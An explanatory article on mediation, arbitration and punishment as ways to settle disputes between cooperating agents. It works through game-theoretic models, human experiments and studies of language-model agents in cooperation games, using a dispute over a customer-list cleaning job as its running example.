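# Mediation and arbitration as alternatives to punishment in disputes between cooperating agents

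## Disputes between cooperating agents and the ways to end them

Mediation and arbitration are two ways to end a dispute with the help of a neutral third party. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement, which each of them may refuse. An arbitrator decides the matter, and the parties agree beforehand to treat the decision as binding. Companies use both in contract disputes, and governments turn to mediators in international crises. Game theorists and computer scientists study such procedures for any agents that gain from working together, whether people, states or computer programs. The obvious alternative is punishment, in which an agent that breaks the terms suffers a loss, and the prospect of that loss deters others from breaking them.

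In this setting, a dispute occurs when agents with a joint interest disagree about what one owes the other or how to divide a gain or a loss. The joint interest matters because two agents with nothing to gain from each other can simply part.

### A quarrel over a dataset

Suppose a retailer's software agent pays a data firm's agent $200 to clean a list of customer records by repairing broken addresses and removing duplicates. When the file comes back, the buyer's agent finds several hundred customers who still appear twice under slightly different spellings, and it asks for a refund. The seller's agent replies that it removed every duplicate, by which it means every identical row, and it has a log of each step. The two firms are the agents' principals, the parties they act for, and both would like to keep trading.

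Companies have begun to draft rules for such disputes. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) and *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) each propose a format in which AI agents could file and resolve disputes. Each is a single company's draft, not an internet standard. Stone points out that a tamper-evident log can prove that an agent took certain steps, but not that those steps gave the client what the client asked for, and this point fits the dataset well.

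The buyer could punish the data firm. Punishment, or a sanction, is a loss imposed on an agent because of what it did, beyond repairing the harm. The buyer's agent might post a damaging review, or a marketplace might fine the firm, but neither gets the retailer a clean list. Compensation is a transfer that repairs the victim's loss, such as a refund or the price of having someone else finish the job. The two are easy to confuse because money can serve either purpose. Stone's draft contains both. The payment sits in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until the outcome is clear, and an arbitrator can return all or part of it to the buyer as compensation. A buyer who files a frivolous complaint forfeits the whole filing fee as a penalty.

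An ordinary mediator would talk to each side, perhaps separately. It might learn that the retailer needs only the customers in one region before Friday, and that the seller can run a looser matching routine at almost no cost. It could then propose that the seller rerun that region tonight and keep the $200, though either side may refuse.

An arbitrator would read the order and the log, decide whether "duplicates" covers near-matches, and issue a decision, called an award. The award might return $80 to the buyer. Neither firm could avoid the award by withdrawing partway through the process.

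Game theory also uses the word "mediator" for a third party that must be involved before the trade. The seller can delegate to it the choice of how carefully to work, and the buyer can delegate the choice of whether to pay. If both delegate, the mediator has the work done properly and the money paid. If only one does, the mediator protects that agent by withholding the agent's effort or payment. This mediator can do little once the file has arrived and the two sides disagree about the word "duplicates", unless both are willing to delegate their next decisions too.

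### The temptation to cheat

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation when each side is tempted to cheat, describes one part of this trade. Each side either cooperates (the seller does careful work, the buyer pays in full) or defects (the seller skimps, the buyer invents a reason to withhold payment). Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
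|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that gives a party more than any alternative, whatever the other party does. The same holds for the seller, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

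Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A buyer who switched to cooperating while the seller still defected would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could defect and rise from 2 to 3. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, identifies a weakness in the concept, which is that it considers only changes one party makes alone. This matters for third parties because they may be able to help two defectors switch together, which would leave both better off.

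Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six large language models on this game with these payoffs and on three related dilemmas. When the models played once, with no further arrangement, all of them defected every time, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before choosing. The dilemma is therefore a real problem for programs that trade on someone's behalf. The prospect of meeting again and facing retaliation can change whether defecting is worthwhile.

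### Four causes, and what a penalty can do about each

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both sides know the payoffs and that neither mistakes one move for another. Real disputes often start when those assumptions fail, and whether punishment helps depends heavily on the cause.

Penalties work best against **deliberate defection**. If every defection is fined, any fine above 1 makes cooperating the dominant action in the game above, because a lone defector then keeps less than 2 and an agent that defects against another defector ends up below 0. If only one defection in four is detected, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same effect on average.

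Compensation can sometimes deter defection without punishment. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 3 and leaves its victim with 0. If the defector must compensate its victim for the 2 it lost, it keeps only 1, which is less than it would have got by cooperating. But a defector that is caught only half the time averages 2, the same as cooperating. At any lower rate of detection, defection is profitable unless the defector is also punished.

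**Accident or misperception** is harder to deal with. The seller may have cleaned the list properly and had the file corrupted on the way, or the buyer's agent may have opened it with the wrong character encoding and seen nonsense. A penalty cannot deter something the agent did not choose, but it can encourage some extra care, such as checking that the file arrived whole. Once the seller is taking every precaution, the penalty only makes trading less worthwhile, and it can end the cooperation it was meant to protect. Suppose three deliveries in ten still fail, each failure brings the seller a fine of 4, and the seller's payoff is otherwise still 2. An honest seller then expects 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8, so it will stay out of the trade if staying out is worth 1.

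When a dispute arises from a misunderstanding, a conversation may achieve more than a sanction. *Notes on Mediation* (UNCITRAL, 2021), published by the United Nations body for trade law, lists clearing up misunderstandings among the uses of mediation. It adds that even when mediation ends without a settlement, the parties can come away understanding the issues better.

**Terms that left the case open** caused the dispute in the dataset example as it stands. The order said "duplicates", and both readings of the word are reasonable. Nobody has broken a term that both sides understood alike, so a penalty has no proper target. The parties need a decision about what the term means, or a new bargain that makes the question moot. Stone's draft separates such disputes from those that code can settle from the record, such as when a signature fails or an agent has exceeded its written authority. A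 case goes to an arbitrator if the acceptance criteria are missing, vague or contradictory, or if the work meets them but is still useless to the buyer. According to Stone, Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, reports that about 40% of cases arise from ambiguous specifications. The figure deserves some caution because Stone's company would supply the arbitrators under this protocol, but the problem is plainly common.

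Once an arbitrator has settled the meaning of an open term, for example by ruling that near-matches count as duplicates, a seller who leaves them in next time can no longer claim to have read the term differently. That breach would be deliberate, and a penalty for it would make sense.

**Private information about strength or value** produces disputes in which nobody has done anything wrong. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. He found two explanations that do not assume irrational leaders. One is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and have a reason to misrepresent them. The other is that they cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain they both prefer. A penalty can help with the second problem by making the promise more credible, but it does much less for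 the first. Fearon notes that similar reasoning appears in work on lawsuits, where each side has private knowledge of how strong its case is.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, give a model in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. Two parties contest a pie of size 1. Fighting shrinks it to θ. Each party is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only the party itself knows which. Equals who fight get half of what remains, θ/2 each, while a strong party that fights a weak one expects the larger share *p*, worth *p*θ. A strong party therefore turns down an even split whenever

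(1 − *q*)*p*θ + *q*θ/2 > 1/2.

Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the pie (θ = 0.8), a strong party beats a weak one with probability *p* = 0.8, and half of all parties are strong. A strong party then expects 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52 from a fight, slightly more than the 0.5 it could get from an even split. So it fights, and when its opponent is also strong, each gets only 0.4 on average. Fining a party for refusing an even split would punish it even though refusing breaches no obligation, and fining it for bluffing would require someone to know its strength, which it keeps private.

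The causes of a dispute are hard to tell apart from outside. A seller who skimped will blame the network or claim to have read the order differently, and an honest seller will give the same explanations. An injured party that punishes on its own judgement will therefore sometimes punish an honest seller. One way a third party can help is by finding out what caused the dispute.

### Two meanings of "mediator"

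Research papers use the word "mediator" for two different things, and readers who miss this will misread a good many results.

A recommending mediator hears the parties, passes on or withholds information, and proposes a settlement. Mediators in law and diplomacy work this way, and UNCITRAL describes them as having no authority to impose a solution. Hörner and colleagues model the same kind of mediator. *Robust Mediators in Large Games (2015)* applies the idea to games with many players, where the mediator recommends an action to each player and players can opt out.

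An acting mediator chooses actions for every agent that has delegated its decision, but it cannot force any agent to delegate. The economist Dov Monderer and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this version. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* restates their definition, in which agents may send the mediator a message and the mediator then plays a joint strategy for those that did. Tennenholtz compares it to a broker, or to a router in a communication network. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria (2023)* describes both versions, along with a third party that can only promise payments and cannot communicate.

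Tewolde and colleagues report that mediation was among the most effective arrangements for getting language models to cooperate. Their mediator acts on the agents' behalf, so the result gives no evidence about whether a neutral party could talk two quarrelling agents into a settlement.

| | Who decides | May a party refuse? | What the third party must know | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
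| **Punishment** | The injured party, or an authority over both | No | Who broke the terms, and whether on purpose | The loss falls anyway |
| **Recommending mediator** | The parties | Yes, until they sign | What each side wants and fears, as far as it will tell | The dispute goes on, or moves to another procedure |
| **Acting mediator** | The mediator, for those who delegated | Yes, before delegating | The possible actions and payoffs, and who has delegated | The mediator acts for the others by its fixed rule, which may mean defecting |
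| **Arbitrator** | The arbitrator | Only before agreeing to arbitrate | The terms and the evidence of what happened | Before agreement, no arbitration; afterwards, the award still binds |

Parties can try mediation first and go to arbitration if it fails. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, offers this combination. The parties set a time limit for the mediation, for which WIPO recommends 60 or 90 days, and if they have not settled by then, either can take the case to an arbitrator. Either party can leave the mediation at any point before signing a settlement, but neither can withdraw from arbitration alone once both have agreed to it.

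### Replacing punishment, or aiming it

Some of these arrangements look like substitutes for punishment but still involve fighting, penalties or court enforcement. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a mediator who can only recommend prevents as much conflict as an arbitrator with the power to enforce. But that mediator must sometimes give up and let two parties who both claim to be strong fight, since otherwise weak parties would claim strength too. An acting mediator that defects against whoever stays outside cuts the outsider's payoff from 3 to 1. WIPO explains that national courts will enforce international arbitration awards under a treaty with more than 165 member states.

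All three therefore still involve a threat of loss, though it may seldom have to be carried out. Mediation and arbitration might replace punishment, so that agents settle and keep to their settlements without facing such a threat. Or they might make punishment rarer and better aimed, by sorting out accidents, vague terms and bluffs before anyone is punished.

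## How punishment sustains cooperation and what it costs

Two traders who expect to meet again can punish each other without outside help. If the seller skimps today, the buyer can refuse to pay in full tomorrow.

### Retaliation between two traders

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that defects alone gets 3 instead of 2. If the two sides trade only once, nothing offsets that extra 1. Suppose instead that after every trade there is a chance *d* of another, and that both sides follow grim trigger, a rule under which each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later trade.

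A party that always cooperates expects 2 from the first trade, 2*d* from the second, 2*d*² from the third and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *d*). A party that defects at the start gets 3 once, and then 1 in each later trade because both sides are now defecting. Cooperation therefore holds if

2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. When *d* is 3/4, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting is worth 6. When *d* is 1/4, cooperating is worth about 2.67 and defecting about 3.33, so the threat of retaliation does not deter defection.

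The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only if the two sides don't know which trade will be their last. If they do know, neither can retaliate after that trade, so both defect in it. Since both will defect in the last trade regardless, neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade.

The threat is credible in one respect, since a party that expects the other to defect forever gains nothing by cooperating alone. But after a defection, both sides would get 2 a round by starting afresh and only 1 by carrying out the threat. A defector who expects to talk the other side into a fresh start has less to fear, so a mediator who always reconciled the parties on the old terms could weaken the deterrent.

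### One mistake between two retaliators

Under grim trigger, even an accident such as one corrupted file ends the cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. A party cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did last. With these payoffs, it deters defection at the same threshold, *d* ≥ 1/2, and allows cooperation to resume after a defection. It still handles mistakes badly, as shown by the following run, in which both sides play tit-for-tat and the seller makes one mistake in round 2.

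| Round | Buyer | Seller | Payoffs (buyer, seller) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | Normal trade |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | The seller's file arrives corrupted |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | The buyer retaliates; the seller copies the buyer's last move |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | The seller retaliates for round 3 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | The buyer retaliates for round 4 |
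| 6 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | The buyer means to cooperate but slips |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Each side copies the other |

During the feud each side averages 1.5 a round. A further mistake can end it either way. If the seller had slipped in round 6, by cooperating when it meant to retaliate, peace would have returned. As the buyer slipped, both sides defect until somebody slips again. The two outcomes are equally likely, so over a very long run the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter in mutual defection and half in the feud. The average payoff is

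¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.5.

This result does not depend on how often mistakes happen, because rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If each side's move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the expected payoff falls to about 1.75 by round 34.

Retaliation may not serve the injured party. Suppose *d* is 3/4 and the buyer knows that the seller plays tit-for-tat and made an honest slip. From that point, retaliating starts the feud, which is worth about 6.86 to the buyer, while overlooking the slip restores normal trade, which is worth 8.

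Generous strategies include this forgiveness. If both sides overlook one defection in three at random, and moves still go wrong one time in a hundred, the long-run average recovers to about 1.97. But forgiveness also weakens deterrence. A deliberate defector gains 1 now and risks losing the partner's next act of cooperation, which is worth 2. If the partner overlooks defections with probability *g*, and the chance of another trade is *d*, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain only when 2*d*(1 − *g*) ≥ 1. With *g* at one third, *d* must be at least 3/4, compared with 1/2 under strict tit-for-tat. With *g* at one half, the threat of retaliation no longer deters deliberate defection.

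Under a contrite strategy, the seller that made the mistake instead accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and both sides cooperate again in round 4. Each side earns 3 in total over rounds 2 and 3, which is 1 less than it would have earned without the mistake. This works only if the seller knows it made a mistake. If the file was sound and the buyer opened it with the wrong character encoding, the retaliation looks unprovoked to the seller, which has no reason to accept it. A neutral third party who can establish whether the seller or the buyer made the mistake could stop the feud without having to forgive deliberate cheats.

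### Paying to punish in a group

Withholding cooperation is an imprecise way to punish someone in a group. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In a common version, four members have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. Since a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token, each member earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Yet each ends with 20 tokens if all four keep everything and 32 if all four contribute everything.

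Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If one contributor stops giving in protest, the free rider loses 8 tokens a round, but so does each of the other two contributors. *When Punishment Pays* argues that the value of costly punishment in a group is that, unlike withdrawal, it can target one individual.

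Experimenters therefore add a second stage. After seeing what everyone gave, each member may pay 1 token to take 3 from another. In the example, five tokens spent punishing the free rider cut its earnings from 44 to 29, less than the 32 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully. If the free rider then contributes, every other member gains 8 tokens a round.

Punishment requires someone to pay the five tokens, but a member who contributes to the pot and leaves the punishing to others gets the same 8 without paying them. This is called second-order free riding. If every member does it, nobody punishes and the threat disappears. If the group breaks up after the round, a selfish member has no reason to punish, since the benefit would go to strangers.

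Many people punish free riders even when they cannot profit from it. In an experiment published in 2002 by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants moved to new groups between rounds, so nobody could benefit later from having reformed a free rider. Participants still paid to punish, and cooperation flourished when they could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used human results from this line of work as a benchmark for language models, and reports that punishment raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of twenty.

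### Punishing the wrong people, and striking back

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested whether that result holds across societies. They ran the four-person game with 1,120 university students in 16 groups of participants from cities including Boston, Zurich, Istanbul, Riyadh and Muscat. The same four people played together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, anonymously and for real money. In the rounds with punishment, each player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the other three.

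Students everywhere punished free riders, with only modest differences between cities. Cities differed more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham but common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, students punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders.

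With punishment available, students in the most cooperative city contributed 90% of their tokens on average, and those in the least cooperative contributed 29%. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment. Free riders in those cities also responded less to being punished, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities. A free rider has little reason to reform if generous members are fined too. In some cities, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment.

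Revenge accounts for part of the antisocial punishment. The more punishment students had received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they dealt out in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the others. Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. These are correlations among 16 places, so they cannot show that better courts would change how people punish. They suggest, however, that private punishment works best where the rule of law and civic norms are strong and people depend on it less.

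Students in that design could not easily target their revenge, because they never learned who had punished them. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let participants retaliate against those who had punished them. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. An earlier version of the paper (Nikiforakis, 2004) reported that participants wasted money on confrontations, and that cooperation declined whether the same people stayed together or met new partners.

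Most disputes between trading partners look more like this experiment than the anonymous one. A data firm that receives a damaging review knows who wrote it and can write one back. If an arbitrator decides the penalty instead of the injured party, the losing side can't retaliate against the decision-maker by undercutting its prices, as it could with a competitor. A bitter loser may still blame the party that brought the case.

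### Whether punishment pays for itself

Higher contributions do not necessarily mean higher earnings, because each punishment in the four-person game destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, measured both the effect of punishment on cooperation and its cost. They recruited 104 people in Boston to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three in four chance of another round after each one. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in the other.

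| Benefit to partner from cooperating | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishment | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% | No significant difference |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% | No significant difference |

In the harsher version, punishment more than doubled cooperation but did not raise average earnings. The people who punished most earned least, and the five top earners never punished. Successful players responded to defection by defecting, much as in tit-for-tat, while unsuccessful players responded with costly punishment. In some pairs the partner punished back, and both lost heavily. The link between punishing and earning less is a correlation, and people inclined to punish may play badly in other ways. The evidence that punishment did not raise average earnings is stronger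 because it comes from comparing treatments.

Dreber and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments. Punishment reduced average payoffs in four of them, made no significant difference in three and raised payoffs in one. The four include Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, in which punishment raised contributions but still lowered payoffs. They also include a 1992 study by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, which compared three arrangements for groups sharing a common resource: talking, sanctions, and talking followed by sanctions. This comparison is directly relevant to mediation because a group that can reach and keep an agreement by talking avoids the cost of sanctions.

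*When Punishment Pays* disputes how much follows from the Boston experiment. Two people can already sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, so paying extra to hurt the partner could hardly have raised earnings. Participants also had to punish instead of cooperating or defecting, whereas in most experiments punishment is a separate, later step. The objection is fair for groups, but it implies that pairs gain little from costly punishment. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found much the same in a two-player game between strong and weak players. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment did not help further, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely to defect again and retaliate. The case for adding costly punishment to ordinary retaliation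 is therefore weak in a dispute between one buyer and one seller.

Punishment is easier to justify in groups that stay together for a long time. It tends to be heaviest in the early rounds, while members are still learning what the others will tolerate. Once free riders start contributing, the threat of punishment alone can keep contributions up, and the group gains from cooperation without spending more on punishment. In the four-person game, full cooperation is worth 12 tokens a round to each member. If early punishment cost each member 40 tokens, they would recover the loss in the fourth round of full cooperation. Simon Gächter and two colleagues found such long-run benefits in a 2008 experiment.

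Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) explain how those benefits might vanish. In the usual experiment, everyone starts each round with a fresh 20 tokens, regardless of earlier losses. But hunters who punish a lazy companion may weaken both him and themselves, so the group catches and eats less the next day, and even less the day after. They add that if a group gives up punishment to avoid this, cooperation may collapse anyway. A heavy fine could similarly weaken a small data firm by leaving it unable to afford the computing time for its next order.

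Engelmann and Nikiforakis also point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when members can choose from more punishment strategies than the standard experiment allows.

Another drawback of punishment is that it can enforce the wrong rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that group members enforced contributions in a game even though contributing was inefficient for the group. Punishment makes people conform to what the punishers expect, so when the terms of a deal can be read two ways, it may enforce the reading of whoever can punish harder.

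### Language models with the power to punish

Human punishment draws on anger, a desire for revenge and a sense of what others expect. A language model agent's behaviour comes from its training and instructions, so sanctions may not work among such agents as they do among people.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment in which people could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing its other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round, so they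 could not target a particular agent for what it had done in earlier rounds.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, in the earlier experiment** | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.07 |
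| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 36.95 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.83 |

Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. Llama contributed about as much as people did and, like them, moved to the sanctioning group, but it almost never punished, and GPT-4o never did. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Favoring rewards saved tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four.

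Contributions of 12.57 tokens should have earned the o3-mini agents at high effort about 47.5 tokens a round before any punishment. They actually earned 36.95, less than if nobody had ever contributed. Punishment is the obvious explanation for the difference of about ten tokens, although this result comes from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less in their tests than ordinary models did. One reasoning model, o1-mini, often justified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff. This difference may not generalise. They tested models available in early 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues every model defected, whether it reasoned or not.

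It is also hard to tell whether the sanctions caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own group. A model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join the sanctioning group, though o3-mini at medium effort joined it every time and still contributed only 11 tokens. To isolate the effect of punishment, an experimenter has to control when it is available.

Teo's working draft applied the Herrmann design to six sizes of one open model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Adding punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The smallest drops are close to zero, but no model showed the twelve-token gain found among people.

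Some of the models punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, while at 32 billion parameters punishment fell mostly on low contributors. Revenge does not explain the misdirected punishment, since agents punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish others in the next. Teo also relabelled punishment as a "deduction", a "fee" or plain "points", but no label reliably raised contributions.

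The evidence is limited, partly because the models are small by current standards. When a program could not read an agent's answer, it recorded a punishment of zero, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher. Teo treats the results on targeting as provisional because they changed with model size and wording.

In another of Teo's tests, the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when told that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when told there would be exactly ten rounds, which is consistent with the retaliation condition. But when Teo told it that the current round was the last, it still contributed its usual amount in almost every setting. It seems to have responded to the general idea that the game might continue without working out what retaliation could still achieve. Another 2026 study that Teo cites found that larger commercial models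 do defect in a known last round, so whether the threat of future retaliation affects an agent may depend on its size.

### Agents that last for one task

All these threats depend on someone still being there to suffer the loss. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that language model agents often do not meet this requirement, because a program creates an agent for a single task and then discards it. Sanctions against such an agent have no effect, and its *d* in the retaliation condition is zero.

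A sanction also has to affect whatever determines how the next agent behaves. Fining an agent for a bad delivery won't change what the next one does unless somebody passes on the record of the fine or changes the instructions. Even a long-lived agent needs a memory that carries over between tasks, or it will treat every partner as new.

The principal usually does last. The data firm will want customers next month, whichever agent cleaned this month's list. If the buyer can always trace an agent to its firm, the original condition holds, with *d* now the chance that the two firms trade again. If the buyer can trace a defecting agent only with probability *r*, the firm gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 in each later round only when the buyer identifies it. Cooperation then requires

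*r* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *r*).

To sustain cooperation, the chance of another trade must be at least 2/3 if the buyer can trace half of all defecting agents, and at least 4/5 if it can trace a quarter. As the traceable share, *r*, approaches zero, the expected number of trades required grows without limit. Traders who refuse to deal with a firm that ignores an arbitrator's award must likewise be able to trace that firm.

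A deposit made in advance can deter cheating by an agent that won't exist long enough to be punished later. If the seller's agent places 2 tokens in escrow and loses them on a proven defection, cheating leaves it with 1 token instead of 3. The deposit works only if the agent's choices reflect its principal's losses and if somebody can establish that a defection took place.

Ye and Tan instead propose giving each agent of this kind a contract that limits its spending, running time and tools. A separate monitor halts any agent that crosses a limit and keeps a record for later audit. Responsibility then falls on the orchestrator, the program that divided up the job and set the limits. In one of their trials, the monitor stopped an agent that had used 56,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) on a budget of 40,000. The agent could exceed its budget because the monitor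 can count the tokens used in a call to the model only after the call is complete.

Halting an agent prevents further harm without punishing anyone, so it works well for accidents. Ye and Tan describe two agents that fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000 over eleven days. A spending limit would have stopped them early, but it does not help decide whether a cleaned customer list meets the order. When a seller's agent finishes within budget, delivers a disputed file and disappears, the two firms still have to settle what the seller owes.

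## Mediators who carry messages and recommend settlements

In the dispute over the customer list, only the retailer knows how much harm the duplicates have done, and only the data firm knows how well its log would stand up in court. A mediator who recommends settlements starts out knowing neither, has no money to add to the deal, and cannot make either firm sign. It is not obvious why such a mediator would help, since the firms could tell each other anything they would tell the mediator.

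The game theorist Roger Myerson argued that a mediator can help by keeping what each side says confidential. A party may admit to a mediator a weakness that it would hide from its opponent, and the mediator can use the admission to shape a proposal without revealing it. In shuttle diplomacy, which Henry Kissinger made popular in the Middle East in the early 1970s, the mediator meets each side privately before proposing terms to both. Hörner and colleagues cite a database in which mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990. Their model of strong and weak parties shows when confidentiality prevents a fight and when it makes no difference.

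### An offer that does not reveal weakness

In the example from the opening section, half of all parties are strong, and fighting destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1. When a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects to get 0.64 and the weak one 0.16. Two evenly matched parties expect 0.4 each. In a lawsuit, a strong party would be one with good evidence, and the lost fifth would be legal costs.

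Suppose someone offers a strong party half the prize, and let *x* be the probability it puts on facing a strong opponent. Fighting is worth 0.4*x* + 0.64(1 − *x*), so it accepts half only if

0.4*x* + 0.64(1 − *x*) ≤ 0.5, or *x* ≥ 7/12.

With no further information *x* is 1/2, a little too low, and the party refuses.

Open talk pushes *x* to one extreme or the other. If the opponent admits to being weak, the strong party will accept no less than 0.64. If the opponent credibly claims to be strong, half looks attractive. A weak party therefore has an incentive to claim strength, which makes its claim hard to believe.

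A mediator who has heard both sides in private can recommend an even split to some pairs in which both parties are strong and to some in which only one is. Economists call this obfuscation, because a strong party offered half can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If at least seven in twelve of the strong parties offered half face a strong opponent, all of them accept, including those that could have had 0.64 by fighting.

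### Honest reports and acceptable offers

Each party privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either recommends a split or ends the talks, following a plan that both parties know in advance. The parties fight if the talks end or if either refuses the split. By a theorem called the revelation principle, any outcome a mediator can bring about can also be reached with a plan under which the parties report honestly and accept any split the mediator recommends, so the search for the best plan can be limited to plans of this kind.

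For the example, the best plan looks like this:

- Two weak parties always get half each.
- An unequal pair gets an even split with probability *u*. Otherwise the strong party gets 0.64 and the weak one 0.36.
- Two strong parties get an even split with probability *s*. Otherwise the mediator ends the talks and they fight.

The plan has to satisfy two constraints. One is acceptance: a strong party offered half must not prefer to fight. With *q* for the share of strong parties, *p* for a strong party's share against a weak one and θ for what remains of the prize after a fight, this means

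1/2 ≥ [(1 − *q*)*u* × *p*θ + *q* × *s* × θ/2] / [(1 − *q*)*u* + *qs*].

The right-hand side is the payoff the strong party expects from fighting after the mediator recommends half. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 0.5 ≥ (0.64*u* + 0.4*s*)/(*u* + *s*), which simplifies to *u* ≤ 5*s*/7. The mediator can hide weak opponents among strong ones only if it also recommends even splits to enough strong pairs.

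The other constraint is honesty. A weak party must expect at least as much from telling the truth as from claiming to be strong:

(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*[*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*θ)] ≥ (1 − *q*)[*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)*p*θ] + *q*[*s*/2 + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)θ].

On the left, the honest weak party gets half against another weak party, and either half or 0.36 against a strong one. On the right, the liar gets half or 0.64 against a weak party. Against a strong one it gets half if the mediator proposes a split, and a fight worth only 0.16 if the talks end. In the example the whole expression reduces to

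0.34*s* ≤ 0.06 + 0.28*u*.

The remaining conditions hold automatically. A weak party accepts even 0.36, because fighting a strong opponent would bring it less than half that, and a strong party gains nothing by pretending to be weak.

Under this plan only strong pairs ever fight, so the mediator wants *s* as large as possible. Hiding weakness helps by loosening the honesty constraint. Each unequal pair that gets an even split makes a false claim of strength less profitable, because the liar misses out on the 0.64, and the mediator can then settle more disputes between two strong parties. Combining the two constraints gives *s* = 3/7 and *u* = 15/49, or about 0.31. A quarter of all pairs consist of two strong parties, and talks end without a settlement in four-sevenths of those cases, so one dispute in seven leads to a fight and the other 86% end peacefully.

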